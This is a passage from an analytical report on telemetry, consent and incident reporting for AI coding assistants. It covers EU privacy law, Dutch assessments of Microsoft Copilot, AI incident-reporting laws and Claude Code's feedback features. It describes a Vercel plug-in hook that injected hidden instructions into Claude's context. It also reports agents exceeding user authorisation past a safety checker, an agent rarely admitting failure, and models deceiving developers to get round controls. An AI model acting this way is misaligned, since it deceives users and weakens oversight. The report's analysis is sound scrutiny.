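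The Commission wanted to move the cookie rule for individuals into the GDPR. The Council would keep it in the ePrivacy Directive and list six purposes that need no consent, as Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, explains. They are:

- transmitting a communication
- providing a service that the user asked for
- counting a service's own audience
- measuring media audiences
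- technical security
- measuring advertising matched to the page's content

Access would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of these purposes, and the company could use the data only for that purpose.

The exceptions don't cover fixing faults or improving the product. A developer might be able to count its users under the audience exception. A report that an assistant had leaked a password might fall under the security exception, but a report of a failed file search probably wouldn't. The developer couldn't later use data collected under the security exception to train a model.

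A company would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany argued for three months. A coding assistant could no longer ask for telemetry consent at every launch after a user had refused.

The most disputed change concerns legitimate interests. The Council's text includes a new article on processing personal data for AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb says the article would presume that companies building or using AI have an overriding interest, so they wouldn't need consent. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, was narrower than that. It allowed companies to rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate", but not where another law explicitly requires consent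 or where the person's own interests prevail. Under that wording, Article 5(3) would still protect the laptop, and the change would matter mostly for data already on the developer's servers. The draft also relaxed the rules on sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets by accident, but not on sensitive data collected through users' prompts.

The Council would also clarify when data with names replaced by codes still counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same data can be personal for the company that controls it and its contractors, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Telemetry that replaces a user's name with a random number would therefore still fall under the GDPR for a developer that can look the number up.

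### The Dutch government and Microsoft

The Dutch public sector has tested Microsoft's telemetry against these rules for eight years. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people, before it uses their data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. SLM Rijk, a team at the Dutch justice ministry, negotiates with Microsoft for the whole central government and has commissioned such assessments of its products.

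The first one, published in November 2018, covered the Office programs on government computers. The ministry's consultants found that Office sent Microsoft records of 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with them. Most of the records described ordinary actions, such as pressing the backspace key several times in a row. Some contained users' text, including the sentences around a word that someone had looked up in the online spelling checker. Users couldn't read the records, which Microsoft had encoded, or turn off the collection.

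After negotiations, Microsoft accepted a contract in 2019 that made it the government's processor for diagnostic data, meaning it could use the data only on the government's instructions. The contract allowed three purposes: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date, and keeping it secure. Microsoft also documented the data, released a tool for viewing it and let administrators choose how much Office sent. Supply Value Consulting's *A critical look at Microsoft Copilot in government environments* notes that the risks differed between the laptop, phone and browser versions. Fixing one version therefore didn't fix the others. Microsoft later offered similar contract terms to its business customers worldwide.

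Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text using an organisation's own documents, raised many of the same problems. SLM Rijk announced the results of its assessment in the memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (December 2024). The assessment found four high risks, three of which concerned "required service data", the technical records that Copilot sends to Microsoft. According to Privacy-Web, a Dutch site on privacy law, these records cover the device and its software, the features a person uses, errors and crashes, and Copilot's communication with other Microsoft services.

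The assessors used the GDPR's right of access to ask Microsoft for the data it held about particular people, but didn't get clear answers. They couldn't establish exactly what the records contained. They also didn't know how long Microsoft kept them, so they couldn't rule out that someone could re-identify the people in the coded records. The remaining high risk was that Copilot's answers could contain false information about people. The IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warned its members that Microsoft also stored prompts and answers for an unclear length of time.

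Microsoft promised that by 4 April 2025 it would publish more detailed categories of service data, with their purposes and usual retention periods, and a guide to reading its answers to access requests. An updated assessment for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, then found no high risks, two medium and nine low, according to Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. Inaccurate information about people was still one of the medium risks. The other was that Microsoft keeps coded service data and telemetry for 18 months, which the assessors considered excessive.

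Microsoft says the three agreed purposes may require it to keep the data for the full 18 months. PPC Land reports that customers can shorten the period only by deleting a user's account or giving up Microsoft 365. The longer Microsoft keeps such detailed records, the easier it becomes to identify the people in them.

The latest reassessment left the advice unchanged. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) wrote on 27 May that public bodies can continue to use Copilot responsibly and that both medium risks remain. Kimmijser works for Microsoft but is candid about the open points. The post also describes a filter, introduced after talks with works councils, that helps stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace messages.

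None of these assessments was a court ruling, and Microsoft changed its practices because a large customer might have stopped buying. The negotiations made the most progress on documentation, purposes and settings, and the least on retention. A smaller operator can run the assessors' most revealing test for free by asking the developer for everything it holds about one named employee and checking whether the answer makes sense.

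### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York require companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. The AI Act calls the company that makes a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". These terms roughly match "developer" and "operator" in this report. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there.

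Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in education, in courts or as safety components of regulated products. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The freelance programmer's coding assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a similar agent that screens job applicants would be.

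For high-risk systems, three articles work together.

1. Article 72 requires the developer to run a monitoring system after the product goes on sale. It must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The data may come from operators or from other sources.
2. Article 26 requires the operator to watch the system in use and to pass relevant information to the developer. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the developer immediately, and then the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
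3. Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national authority, investigate them, and avoid altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry before telling the authority.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a security compromise alone does not trigger Article 73. EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, would fall outside the article unless it had caused one of these harms.

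The Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, whatever the model is used for. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, including shorter deadlines for more serious incidents.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
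|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator of a high-risk system, to the developer and then the authorities | A serious incident | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system, to the national authority | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
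| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
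| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | 2018 |

An amendment to the AI Act that the Council approved in June 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already subject to safety law to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. But it binds only developers of high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter defines those systems, so it is doubtful whether an authority could enforce Article 73 before that chapter applies.

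When one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, any serious incident report goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Reporting is harder for developers that sell through other companies' products, because the company that trains the model, the one that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product may each hold only part of the record. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in information.

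California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

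The danger that triggers California's 24-hour deadline can also lead a developer to contact the police, which a later section covers.

For most developers, the GDPR's notification deadline will come up more often than any AI-specific one because it applies to ordinary leaks, including leaks of the problem reports themselves. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council wants to require notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. The Council would also give each country a single portal for reports under different EU laws.

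### Can a developer meet these duties from its own servers?

Developers can meet some of these duties without data from users. A developer can detect the theft of model weights from its own security logs. A model that deceives its developer during internal work leaves traces in the developer's systems. Failure rates and misuse patterns appear in inference traffic, if the developer keeps it.

Inference traffic contains much of an agent's history. When a coding assistant deletes a file, the command and its result usually go back to the model in the next request. Whoever runs the model has therefore already received most of the evidence, but with zero data retention the complete record may remain only on the user's disk or in the operator's logs.

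Server logs do not show the harm an AI system causes. If an assistant tells a nurse the wrong dose and a patient dies, the logs contain only an ordinary question and a plausible answer. The hospital has to connect the death to that answer and tell the developer, which is the purpose of Article 26. Consumers have no such duty, so developers of consumer products depend on complaints, press reports and lawsuits to learn of harm.

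| What the developer needs to know | Where the evidence is | Does it need a report from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone stole the model's weights | The developer's security logs | No |
| How often a kind of failure occurs | Inference traffic, if retained; otherwise telemetry | Only if it keeps no traffic |
| What an agent did in one session | Inference traffic, the user's disk, the operator's logs | Often, because retention periods are short |
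| Whether anyone came to harm | The user, the operator, a hospital or the police | Yes |

None of these laws requires a reporting channel inside the product, such as a feedback button or model-initiated reports, so a developer can't justify one by claiming that the law demands it. Article 72 requires a system for collecting data, but that system could include an email address, a telephone line or a clause in the operator's contract. The code of practice comes closest to requiring one. It asks the companies that sign it to make it easier for users and other businesses to report serious incidents, and to look for incidents in sources such as news coverage and public databases. California put its public channel in the government, where anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

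A duty to report doesn't give the developer permission to collect data. The GDPR lets a company use personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only as far as the obligation makes that necessary. A law that requires a company to report what it has discovered doesn't authorise it to copy a user's disk to discover more. To collect evidence from a laptop in the EU, the developer still needs the user's consent, an exception under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive or a specific legal power.

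The deadlines also give developers a reason to collect less information. Most start when the developer becomes aware of or discovers an incident, so a company that collects less has fewer reports to file. Article 72 counters this by requiring active monitoring, but only for high-risk systems. For other systems, a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any, and one that builds a good feedback channel takes on more legal work than its competitors. Regulators could weaken this incentive by treating prompt reports leniently. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment and requires the removal of identifying details. Underreporting remains likely where companies fear for their secrets, and Pustozerova and colleagues note the same problem with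 the treaty banning biological weapons.

Staged reporting fits these laws well because Article 73 lets a developer meet the deadline with an incomplete first report and complete it after the user or operator agrees to share the log.

Suppose again that the programmer's assistant used a password from the client's files to enter an unrelated system. Unless serious harm followed, the AI-specific laws would probably not require a report, because the assistant isn't a high-risk system. The GDPR might require one if the system it entered held personal data. That system's owner would then have 72 hours from learning of the intrusion to notify the data protection authority, but may learn of it only if the programmer or Anthropic tells them.

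## Asking for permission

The law often requires a user's consent, but a company can get it from someone who doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Before agreeing to send a report, the user needs to know who is asking, what the program will send, who will receive it, how long the recipient will keep it and what happens if the user refuses.

Claude Code gives programmers only part of the information they need when it asks for a session transcript. After the satisfaction survey, it may ask, "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" The programmer can tell who wants the transcript and why. But only Anthropic's documentation explains that the upload includes source code and file contents unchanged, and that Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Two more sentences beside the question would cover what the upload contains and how long Anthropic keeps it.

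Users lose nothing by refusing that question, but if they turn off telemetry, they lose remote control and some other features of Claude Code. A user who discovers this afterwards may well turn telemetry back on. A developer that makes features depend on data collection should mention the loss next to the switch.

### Who is asking: the Vercel plug-in

In April 2026 the programmer Akshay Chugh was using Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel when Claude asked for permission to share prompts. This "felt wrong" to Chugh, and he read the source code of Vercel's plug-in. Based on TechRadar's account and the plug-in's documentation, the question reached his screen in four steps.

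1. The plug-in had installed a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at set moments. This one ran whenever the user submitted a prompt, in any project.
2. The hook added instructions to the text that the model receives.
3. Following those instructions, Claude put the question to the user. It looked like any other question from Claude Code, and nothing on the screen showed that a plug-in was behind it.
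4. Claude then ran a shell command that wrote the answer, "enabled" or "disabled", to a settings file.

The plug-in sent data whatever the user answered, and only the text of the user's prompts was optional. At the start of each session it sent a device identifier, the operating system, the frameworks it had detected and the version of Vercel's command-line program. It also sent the full text of the shell commands that Claude ran, which can contain file paths, customers' names or passwords. In the question, Vercel described this as "anonymous usage data such as skill injection patterns and tools used".

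A user who answered "no" therefore stopped only one flow of data. Vercel's documentation at the time explained this and gave a separate environment variable that turned everything off. But ww-w.ai points out in *Delete the Vercel Claude Code Plugin. Here's Why I Did* that the file lay eight folders deep in a hidden directory. This programmer had used the plug-in daily for months without knowing about the telemetry, while building a tool to check plug-ins for such behaviour. The device identifier also never changed, so it linked every session on the machine, including work for different clients.

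Vercel did not answer TechRadar's request for comment, but an engineer who had worked on the plug-in, posting as andrewqu, replied to critics on Hacker News. The engineer made these points:

- The plug-in ran in every project because Vercel wanted to help people start new apps, which contain no Vercel files yet.
- The data was anonymous, because the identifier was random and had no link to a Vercel account.
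- Vercel collected prompt text only after an explicit yes, and an unanswered question counted as a no.
- Claude Code gave plug-ins no better way to put a question to the user.
- Without any measurements, Vercel couldn't tell which parts of the plug-in triggered too often or weren't useful.

Treating silence as a refusal was the right choice. The claim of anonymity is weak, because a random identifier does not hide a customer's name or a password inside a shell command. One user planned to tell colleagues to assume that every secret on a machine that had used the plug-in was compromised. Another commenter replied that anyone who lets an agent handle secrets has already exposed them, which is partly true. But users can approve or refuse each of the agent's commands, and they had no such control over the plug-in's uploads.

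The limits of Claude Code explain why Claude asked the question, but not why Vercel collected shell commands without asking. Users installed the plug-in by running a command in a terminal, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *The Vercel plugin on Claude Code wants to read your prompts* noted that a Vercel employee had written the installer. Vercel could have asked for permission there, before any data left the machine. Chugh asked Vercel to make all the telemetry opt-in, describe it in plain language and limit it to Vercel projects. The engineer conceded that some of the measures were "a little aggressive" and promised clearer wording.

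Under Anthropic's rules for plug-ins in its directory, a plug-in may collect only the data it needs to perform its function, and must not collect "extraneous conversation data, even for logging purposes". It must not hide its instructions to Claude, and it must not make Claude use other tools unless the user wants that. Collecting shell commands from unrelated projects seems to breach the first rule. None of the rules explicitly requires a plug-in to identify itself when it asks the user something.

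Anthropic reviews the plug-ins it lists, yet its directory has included this one, with a count of 227,688 installations. A programmer who writes such hooks said in the same discussion that nothing in Claude Code enforced the policy, because a hook with an empty filter received every prompt in every project. The programmer suggested that plug-ins declare which projects they apply to, and that Claude Code label questions that come from plug-ins. Such a label would have shown Chugh that the question came from the plug-in.

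Vercel later reduced what the plug-in does automatically and what it sends. According to Vercel's updated documentation, the plug-in sends at most one "active today" event per day, one event on first use, and its version number, with a new random identifier for each request. It doesn't collect prompts, commands, file paths or project names, so it no longer needs to ask about prompts. The telemetry is still on by default.

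### Opt-in or opt-out

Programmers have long argued about whether even a daily event should be on by default. The most careful debate was in 2023, over Go, a programming language developed at Google. Russ Cox, who led the project, argued that maintainers need automatic measurements because users don't report enough. *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023) gives the example of a fault that nobody reported over three years of releases, and that the team found only while investigating something else.

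*The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) describes a plan to collect very little data. Go's tools would keep counters in weekly files on the user's own computer. The project would review each new measurement in public and set a sampling rate for it, so that only as many computers reported as necessary. The system would be on by default, with an easy and lasting way to opt out.

The argument for that default is statistical. Estimating a percentage to within one point, with 99% confidence, takes about 16,600 randomly sampled reports, however many users there are. With two million users, a weekly estimate would need a report from each user about once every 120 weeks. If only 1% of users opted in, each of those 20,000 people would have to report nearly every week.

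Users who opt in to sending reports are volunteers, and they may differ from users who don't. The error from missing users equals the share of users who send nothing multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose the groups differ by 20 percentage points in how often they use some feature. The estimate is off by one point if 5% of users opt out, and by almost 20 points if 99% never opt in.

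Many Go users still objected. Cox (2023), in *Go and telemetry*, invited comments on the project's mailing list, and the first person to reply liked most of the approach but added, "Opt out is a non-starter for me, sorry." According to The Register's *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*, the Go team initially rejected opt-in because too few people would take part for the data to be useful. In the project's GitHub discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one participant replied that an unobtrusive opt-in would largely settle the ethical objections and might be worth choosing even if it provided a tenth of the value.

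Sixteen days after publishing the proposal, Cox changed the telemetry to opt-in. Go gave up the random sample for the sake of consent, even though it planned to collect nothing more revealing than counters. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) described the feedback as mostly constructive and mostly positive, so Cox was not simply giving in to criticism.

Participants in the Go discussion also suggested ways to get more volunteers. The tools could occasionally remind people who had not yet decided. Users could agree for a limited period, such as until the end of the year, which might make it easier to say yes. Both ideas would work for an AI assistant.

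In April 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began collecting telemetry by default from its command-line program, GitHub CLI. Starting with version 2.91.0, the program sent telemetry unless the user turned it off. GitHub (2026) said it wanted to know whether people used new commands so that it could improve or redesign them. In its documentation, GitHub also cited AI agents' growing use of the program.

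Each event includes the name of the command and its options, but GitHub's examples don't include the values the user typed after them. It also includes the operating system, a device identifier and the name of any agent that ran the command. When someone installs a skill, the event includes the skill's name if its repository is public. GitHub offers a mode that prints exactly what the program would send without sending it, which most telemetry does not allow. Users can opt out in three ways, but none of them covers extensions to the program, which may collect their own data.

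Critics objected that most users would not know the telemetry was on. Masiero reports in *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection* that GitHub at first mentioned it only in the release notes and documentation, and announced it on its blog afterwards. The maintainers of the Arch Linux operating system turned the telemetry off by default in their copy of the program. Some programmers thought the criticism excessive because GitHub CLI exists to send requests to GitHub, which can already count them. This weakens both the privacy complaint and GitHub's case for needing the telemetry.

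GitHub applied the same default to much more sensitive data. In March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data may include prompts, answers, the code around the cursor, file names and the project's structure. GitHub exempted business customers and anyone who had already opted out of a related setting, and it promised that people who opt out keep every feature.

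GitHub's main argument was that training on data from real use improves its models. Training on data from Microsoft's employees had raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted in several programming languages, and GitHub expected data from a wider range of users to help further. It also pointed to common practice in the industry. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's own discussion of the change. vmg12, in *If you don't opt out by Apr 24 GitHub will train*, called it "absurd" to enrol users automatically.

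GitHub does not train on private code that is merely stored on its servers, but if a programmer uses Copilot on a private project, the code that Copilot processes can become training data. Some critics described this as training on private repositories, which is only partly right. Under the new terms described in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who don't opt out grant GitHub a licence to use this code for training. A freelance programmer on a personal plan could therefore give GitHub a client's code by not opting out.

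Docker, a company that makes tools for packaging and running software, leaves telemetry on by default in its Docker Agent but displays a notice the first time the program starts. The notice is better than a line in the release notes, but the data collected includes the arguments that users type after a command.

| Product | If the user does nothing | What the company receives by default |
|---|---|---|
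| Vercel plug-in, April 2026 | It sends everything except prompt text | Device identifier, tools used, full shell commands |
| Vercel plug-in, later version | It sends telemetry | A daily "active" event, first use, version |
| GitHub CLI | It sends telemetry | Commands and option names, device identifier, type of agent |
| Copilot, individual plans | GitHub may train on the data | Prompts, answers, nearby code, file names |
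| Docker Agent | It sends telemetry after showing a notice | Commands with their arguments, tool names, amount of text processed |
| Go, revised 2023 plan | It sends nothing | Nothing |
| Claude Code's transcript question | It sends nothing | Nothing |

Techzine suggests that the difference between opt-in and opt-out is often more about expectations and communication than technology. The default also determines who ends up in the data, as the Go calculation shows, and whether they made any decision at all. Opt-out is easiest to defend when the data is as limited as Vercel's daily event and the program gives notice before sending anything. Even then, EU law generally requires consent.

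The sampling argument can't justify sending prompts, code or transcripts by default. To measure how often file search fails, a developer needs a random sample, but that sample only has to contain counters. To find out why it fails, the developer needs a few sessions in which it failed, and those can come from people who agreed to share them.

### What counts as an answer

A user can also send data by pressing a button that seems to mean no. In 2025, a Claude Code user who had opted out of helping to improve Anthropic's models wondered about the program's recurring survey, "How is Claude doing this session?", which offers ratings from 1 to 3 and 0 for "Dismiss". Key Discussions' *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* reports that after the user pressed 0, a message appeared for about two seconds, thanking the user for the feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's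 models.

The user took this to mean that Anthropic might now store the whole session and train on it. The post quotes the message from memory and offers no evidence that a transcript left the computer. But the suspicion was reasonable. ConductAtlas' *Feedback Triggers Full Conversation Storage* notes that under Anthropic's privacy policy, a thumbs up or thumbs down counts as feedback and makes the company keep the whole conversation. Someone who knew that rule would expect it to apply when they saw the word "feedback".

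According to Anthropic's current documentation, choosing "Dismiss" records only a rating, sending a transcript requires a separate "Yes", and Anthropic can't train models on the rating or the transcript. "Dismiss" therefore still sends Anthropic the fact that the user dismissed the question. A user who wants to send nothing has to turn the survey off.

Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by not thanking people for feedback when they had declined to give any. A button marked "Dismiss" should close the question and send nothing, or its label should say that it records a response. The same applies to closing a window, pressing Enter to continue working, or typing the next prompt without answering. Key Discussions raises the harder question of whether a user who begins the next message with "Good job" has given feedback to OpenAI, whose terms also allow training on conversations that receive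 feedback. A developer can settle that by counting only clicks on buttons it has labelled as feedback.

### How often to ask

A developer could ask permission for each report separately, but people stop reading questions they see too often. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and over time pay less attention to what they approve. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports the same loss of attention at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

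Both companies now have a second model check many actions in place of the user. Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, which usually leads the agent to try something safer without involving anyone. About 7% of chats in this mode include an interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

The 93% acceptance rate may not reflect inattention, because careful readers would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Cursor's checker allows about 96% of what it reviews. Neither company measured whether people read the prompts, and both were promoting a feature to replace them. Still, people probably read the fiftieth request of the day less closely than the first.

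These prompts concern an agent's actions. A user has to approve them to get the work done, but can refuse to send a report without delaying anything. A tired user is therefore more likely to dismiss a request for a report unread than to accept it, so the developer loses some reports but nobody's data is exposed. The companies' figures can't confirm this, since neither company counts requests to send reports separately.

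The finding applies much more directly when the model sends the report itself. Sanity's `give_feedback` is an ordinary tool, so if the assistant asks before using it, the request appears among requests to run tests and edit files. Someone in the habit of approving those requests will probably approve the report too. Vercel's question had the same advantage because it appeared in the middle of a working session and looked like part of it.

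A request for a report should therefore look different from a request to run a command, and it should come at a natural pause. Claude Code lets users choose "Don't ask again" when it asks for a transcript, and a setting controls how often the survey appears. The EU Council has proposed a wait of at least four months after a refusal before asking again. For error codes and other fixed fields, the developer can ask once and let the permission expire after a few months. For text from a session, it makes more sense to ask each time, because the programmer can't know in advance what a session will contain.

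### Who may answer

The person using an AI system may not have the right to approve a report, because an employer or other operator often owns the files. The operator's administrator can refuse for everyone by turning reports off, or can agree for everyone. For example, when the administrator of an organisation that uses Anthropic's own API joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program, Anthropic may train on material from the organisation's sessions. An employee's objection should still count, so a sensible rule is to let either the employee or the administrator stop a report, even if the other has agreed to it.

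Some organisations responded to Copilot's new default by stating their rules. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* reminds people at Washington State University that the university has approved Copilot only under licences it manages. They may not use a personal plan with university code unless they have turned off training and obtained prior written approval.

The freelance programmer's client has no such control over the programmer's laptop. It can forbid reports in the contract, and it may be able to help enforce that. Anthropic allows the settings that turn off reports to go in a file stored with the project's code, so the client could include one that disables `/feedback` and the survey. The programmer could delete the file, and it wouldn't stop a plug-in like Vercel's, but it would keep the programmer from accidentally agreeing to send a report.

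A programmer's consent to sending a report doesn't legally cover a client's customers whose details are in it. It doesn't cover them morally either, because the programmer gives up nothing when the customers' names leave the laptop. The only real protection is to keep their details out of the report.

Sometimes there is no person to ask. Vendure, which makes software for online shops, turns its telemetry off automatically when it detects any of 15 automated build services. GitHub CLI still sends telemetry in such cases and records in each event whether an automated system or an agent ran the command. An agent may run the program for someone who has never used it directly or seen the announcement, and GitHub treats that person's silence as agreement too.

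An AI system may also answer a permission request. Anthropic tells programmers that when another company builds Claude Code into its own product, that company's software can receive the permission requests and decide how to answer them. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a checking model decides most permission prompts in the user's place. So if a reporting tool needs approval, software may approve a report that no person has seen.

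Anthropic designed its checker to be strict about consent. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. It treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its authorisation, the checker still let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

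In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix that does more good than harm. A checker could make the same mistake with reports. A user who asks the assistant to get the file search working hasn't agreed to let it send the session to Anthropic, and agreeing to one report doesn't mean agreeing to the next.

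Vercel's plug-in had a related weakness, because Claude asked the question, interpreted the reply and recorded it. The only evidence of consent was the word "enabled" in a file. Nobody has reported that Claude wrote it without a clear yes, but the file couldn't have shown who answered or what they had read.

Jenkins and colleagues list what a person needs to oversee an AI agent: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. The same list can be used to test whether someone is in a position to approve a report. An agent fails this test because it has no authority over the client's code, although it may understand the session better than the programmer does.

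When nobody is available to give permission, the report can wait. The reporting tool can save the draft on the programmer's disk, carry on with the task and ask in the morning, when the programmer has time to read it. It doesn't need to stop work, as Claude Code does in auto mode after the checker has refused three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then turns to the user, or shuts down if it is running without a screen.

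## Letting the user review a report before it is sent

Saving a report until morning helps only if the programmer can then read it and decide whether to send it. Anthropic has built this step into Claude Code as "Claude-drafted feedback". The assistant writes a report about a problem with Claude Code, the program saves it on the user's disk, and the user decides what happens to it. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026), drafting first appeared on 16 July 2026. It now requires version 2.1.238 or later.

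### From a failed search to a draft

Claude writes the draft with a built-in tool called SendFeedback, which, despite its name, only saves it. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the tool when:

- a tool or command keeps failing
- it can't help with something the user asked for
- the user points out a mistake, or Claude notices one of its own
- the user asks it to file feedback

The freelance programmer's five failed searches would count as a repeated tool failure. Claude will probably draft fewer reports about its own mistakes than it should, since the agent that Kumar and colleagues tested almost never declared a failure.

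A card then appears above the prompt with the draft's title. The user can open the draft with 1, send it unchanged by pressing 2 twice, or dismiss the card with 0. After a dismissal, Claude Code offers to turn the feature off, and it stops offering once the user has declined twice. By default, a session shows at most three cards. After that, the user sees only a count of waiting drafts at the bottom of the screen.

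Running `/feedback` without text opens the queue, which holds up to ten drafts from all of the user's sessions, including drafts whose cards never appeared. A draft expires after 30 days, or sooner if the user has set Claude Code to keep its local files for less time. If the user leaves with `/exit` while drafts from that session are waiting, Claude Code asks whether to review or discard them.

### What happens to one draft

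Suppose Claude titles its draft "File search keeps timing out" and writes in the details: "File search timed out five times while I looked for the loyalty-discount rule in Acme's billing code. Opening the file directly worked." The title is harmless, but the details name the client and describe part of its product.

| What the programmer does | What the programmer has seen | What Anthropic receives | What happens to the draft |
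|---|---|---|---|
| Presses 2 twice on the card | The title | Title, area and details as Claude wrote them; the Claude Code version, operating system and model; IDs of recent requests to the model | Claude Code deletes it |
| Opens the draft and sends it with "Send transcript" at yes | Title, area, details and the transcript setting | All of the above, with any edits, plus the conversation | Claude Code deletes it |
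| Opens the draft, changes "Send transcript" to no and sends it | Title, area, details and the transcript setting | The same report without the conversation | Claude Code deletes it |
| Presses 0 on the card | The title | No report | It stays in the queue |
| Discards it from the queue | Whatever the programmer opened | No report | Claude Code deletes it |
| Does nothing for 30 days | Possibly only the count | No report | Claude Code deletes it |

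Claude Code also records the working directory in the draft so that it can find the transcript later, but it doesn't send the directory. This is sensible because folders are often named after clients.

Dismissing the draft only prevents Anthropic from receiving a second copy of the text, which it would keep under different terms. The text has already reached Anthropic, whose servers run the model that wrote it.

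### Sending from the card

A report sent from the card never includes the transcript, so a programmer in a hurry sends the least data. This is a good choice because people who send a report without reviewing it are the least likely to have thought about the client's code.

However, the card shows only the title, so the programmer approves details they haven't read, which in this example include the client's name. Anthropic could fix this by having Claude keep the details as general as the title, or by showing the details on the card. Showing them would add two sentences in this case, which the programmer could check in a few seconds.

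The request IDs also need an explanation. Each ID identifies a call to the model, so it could help an engineer find the stored prompt and answer if Anthropic still has them. A user who sends a report without a transcript would reasonably expect the conversation to stay as restricted as conversations that haven't been sent as feedback. Anthropic's description of the feature doesn't make clear whether it does, but a sentence on the review screen could explain this.

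### Sending from the review screen

A programmer who opens the draft can edit its title, area and details, and can see the setting for including the conversation. This setting defaults to yes if the session's transcript is still available, which it usually is, because Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default and drafts for no longer than that. So a programmer who removes Acme's name from the draft and presses send still sends the name, along with the source code and anything else in the conversation, unless they also change the setting.

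Anthropic handles a similar request quite differently after its satisfaction survey, as its data-usage documentation describes:

| | Transcript after the survey | Transcript with a Claude-drafted report |
|---|---|---|
| How the user agrees | Selects "Yes" to a separate question | Leaves a setting at yes and sends the report |
| Retention | Up to 6 months | 5 years, as for `/feedback` |
| Training | Anthropic rules it out | Anthropic may use feedback to improve its "products and services" |

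The user thus has to agree more explicitly to the copy that Anthropic keeps for six months than to the one it keeps for five years. Anthropic says that it may train on chats and coding sessions from commercial accounts if the customer explicitly submits feedback or bug reports, so a transcript that a business user sends with a draft may become training data.

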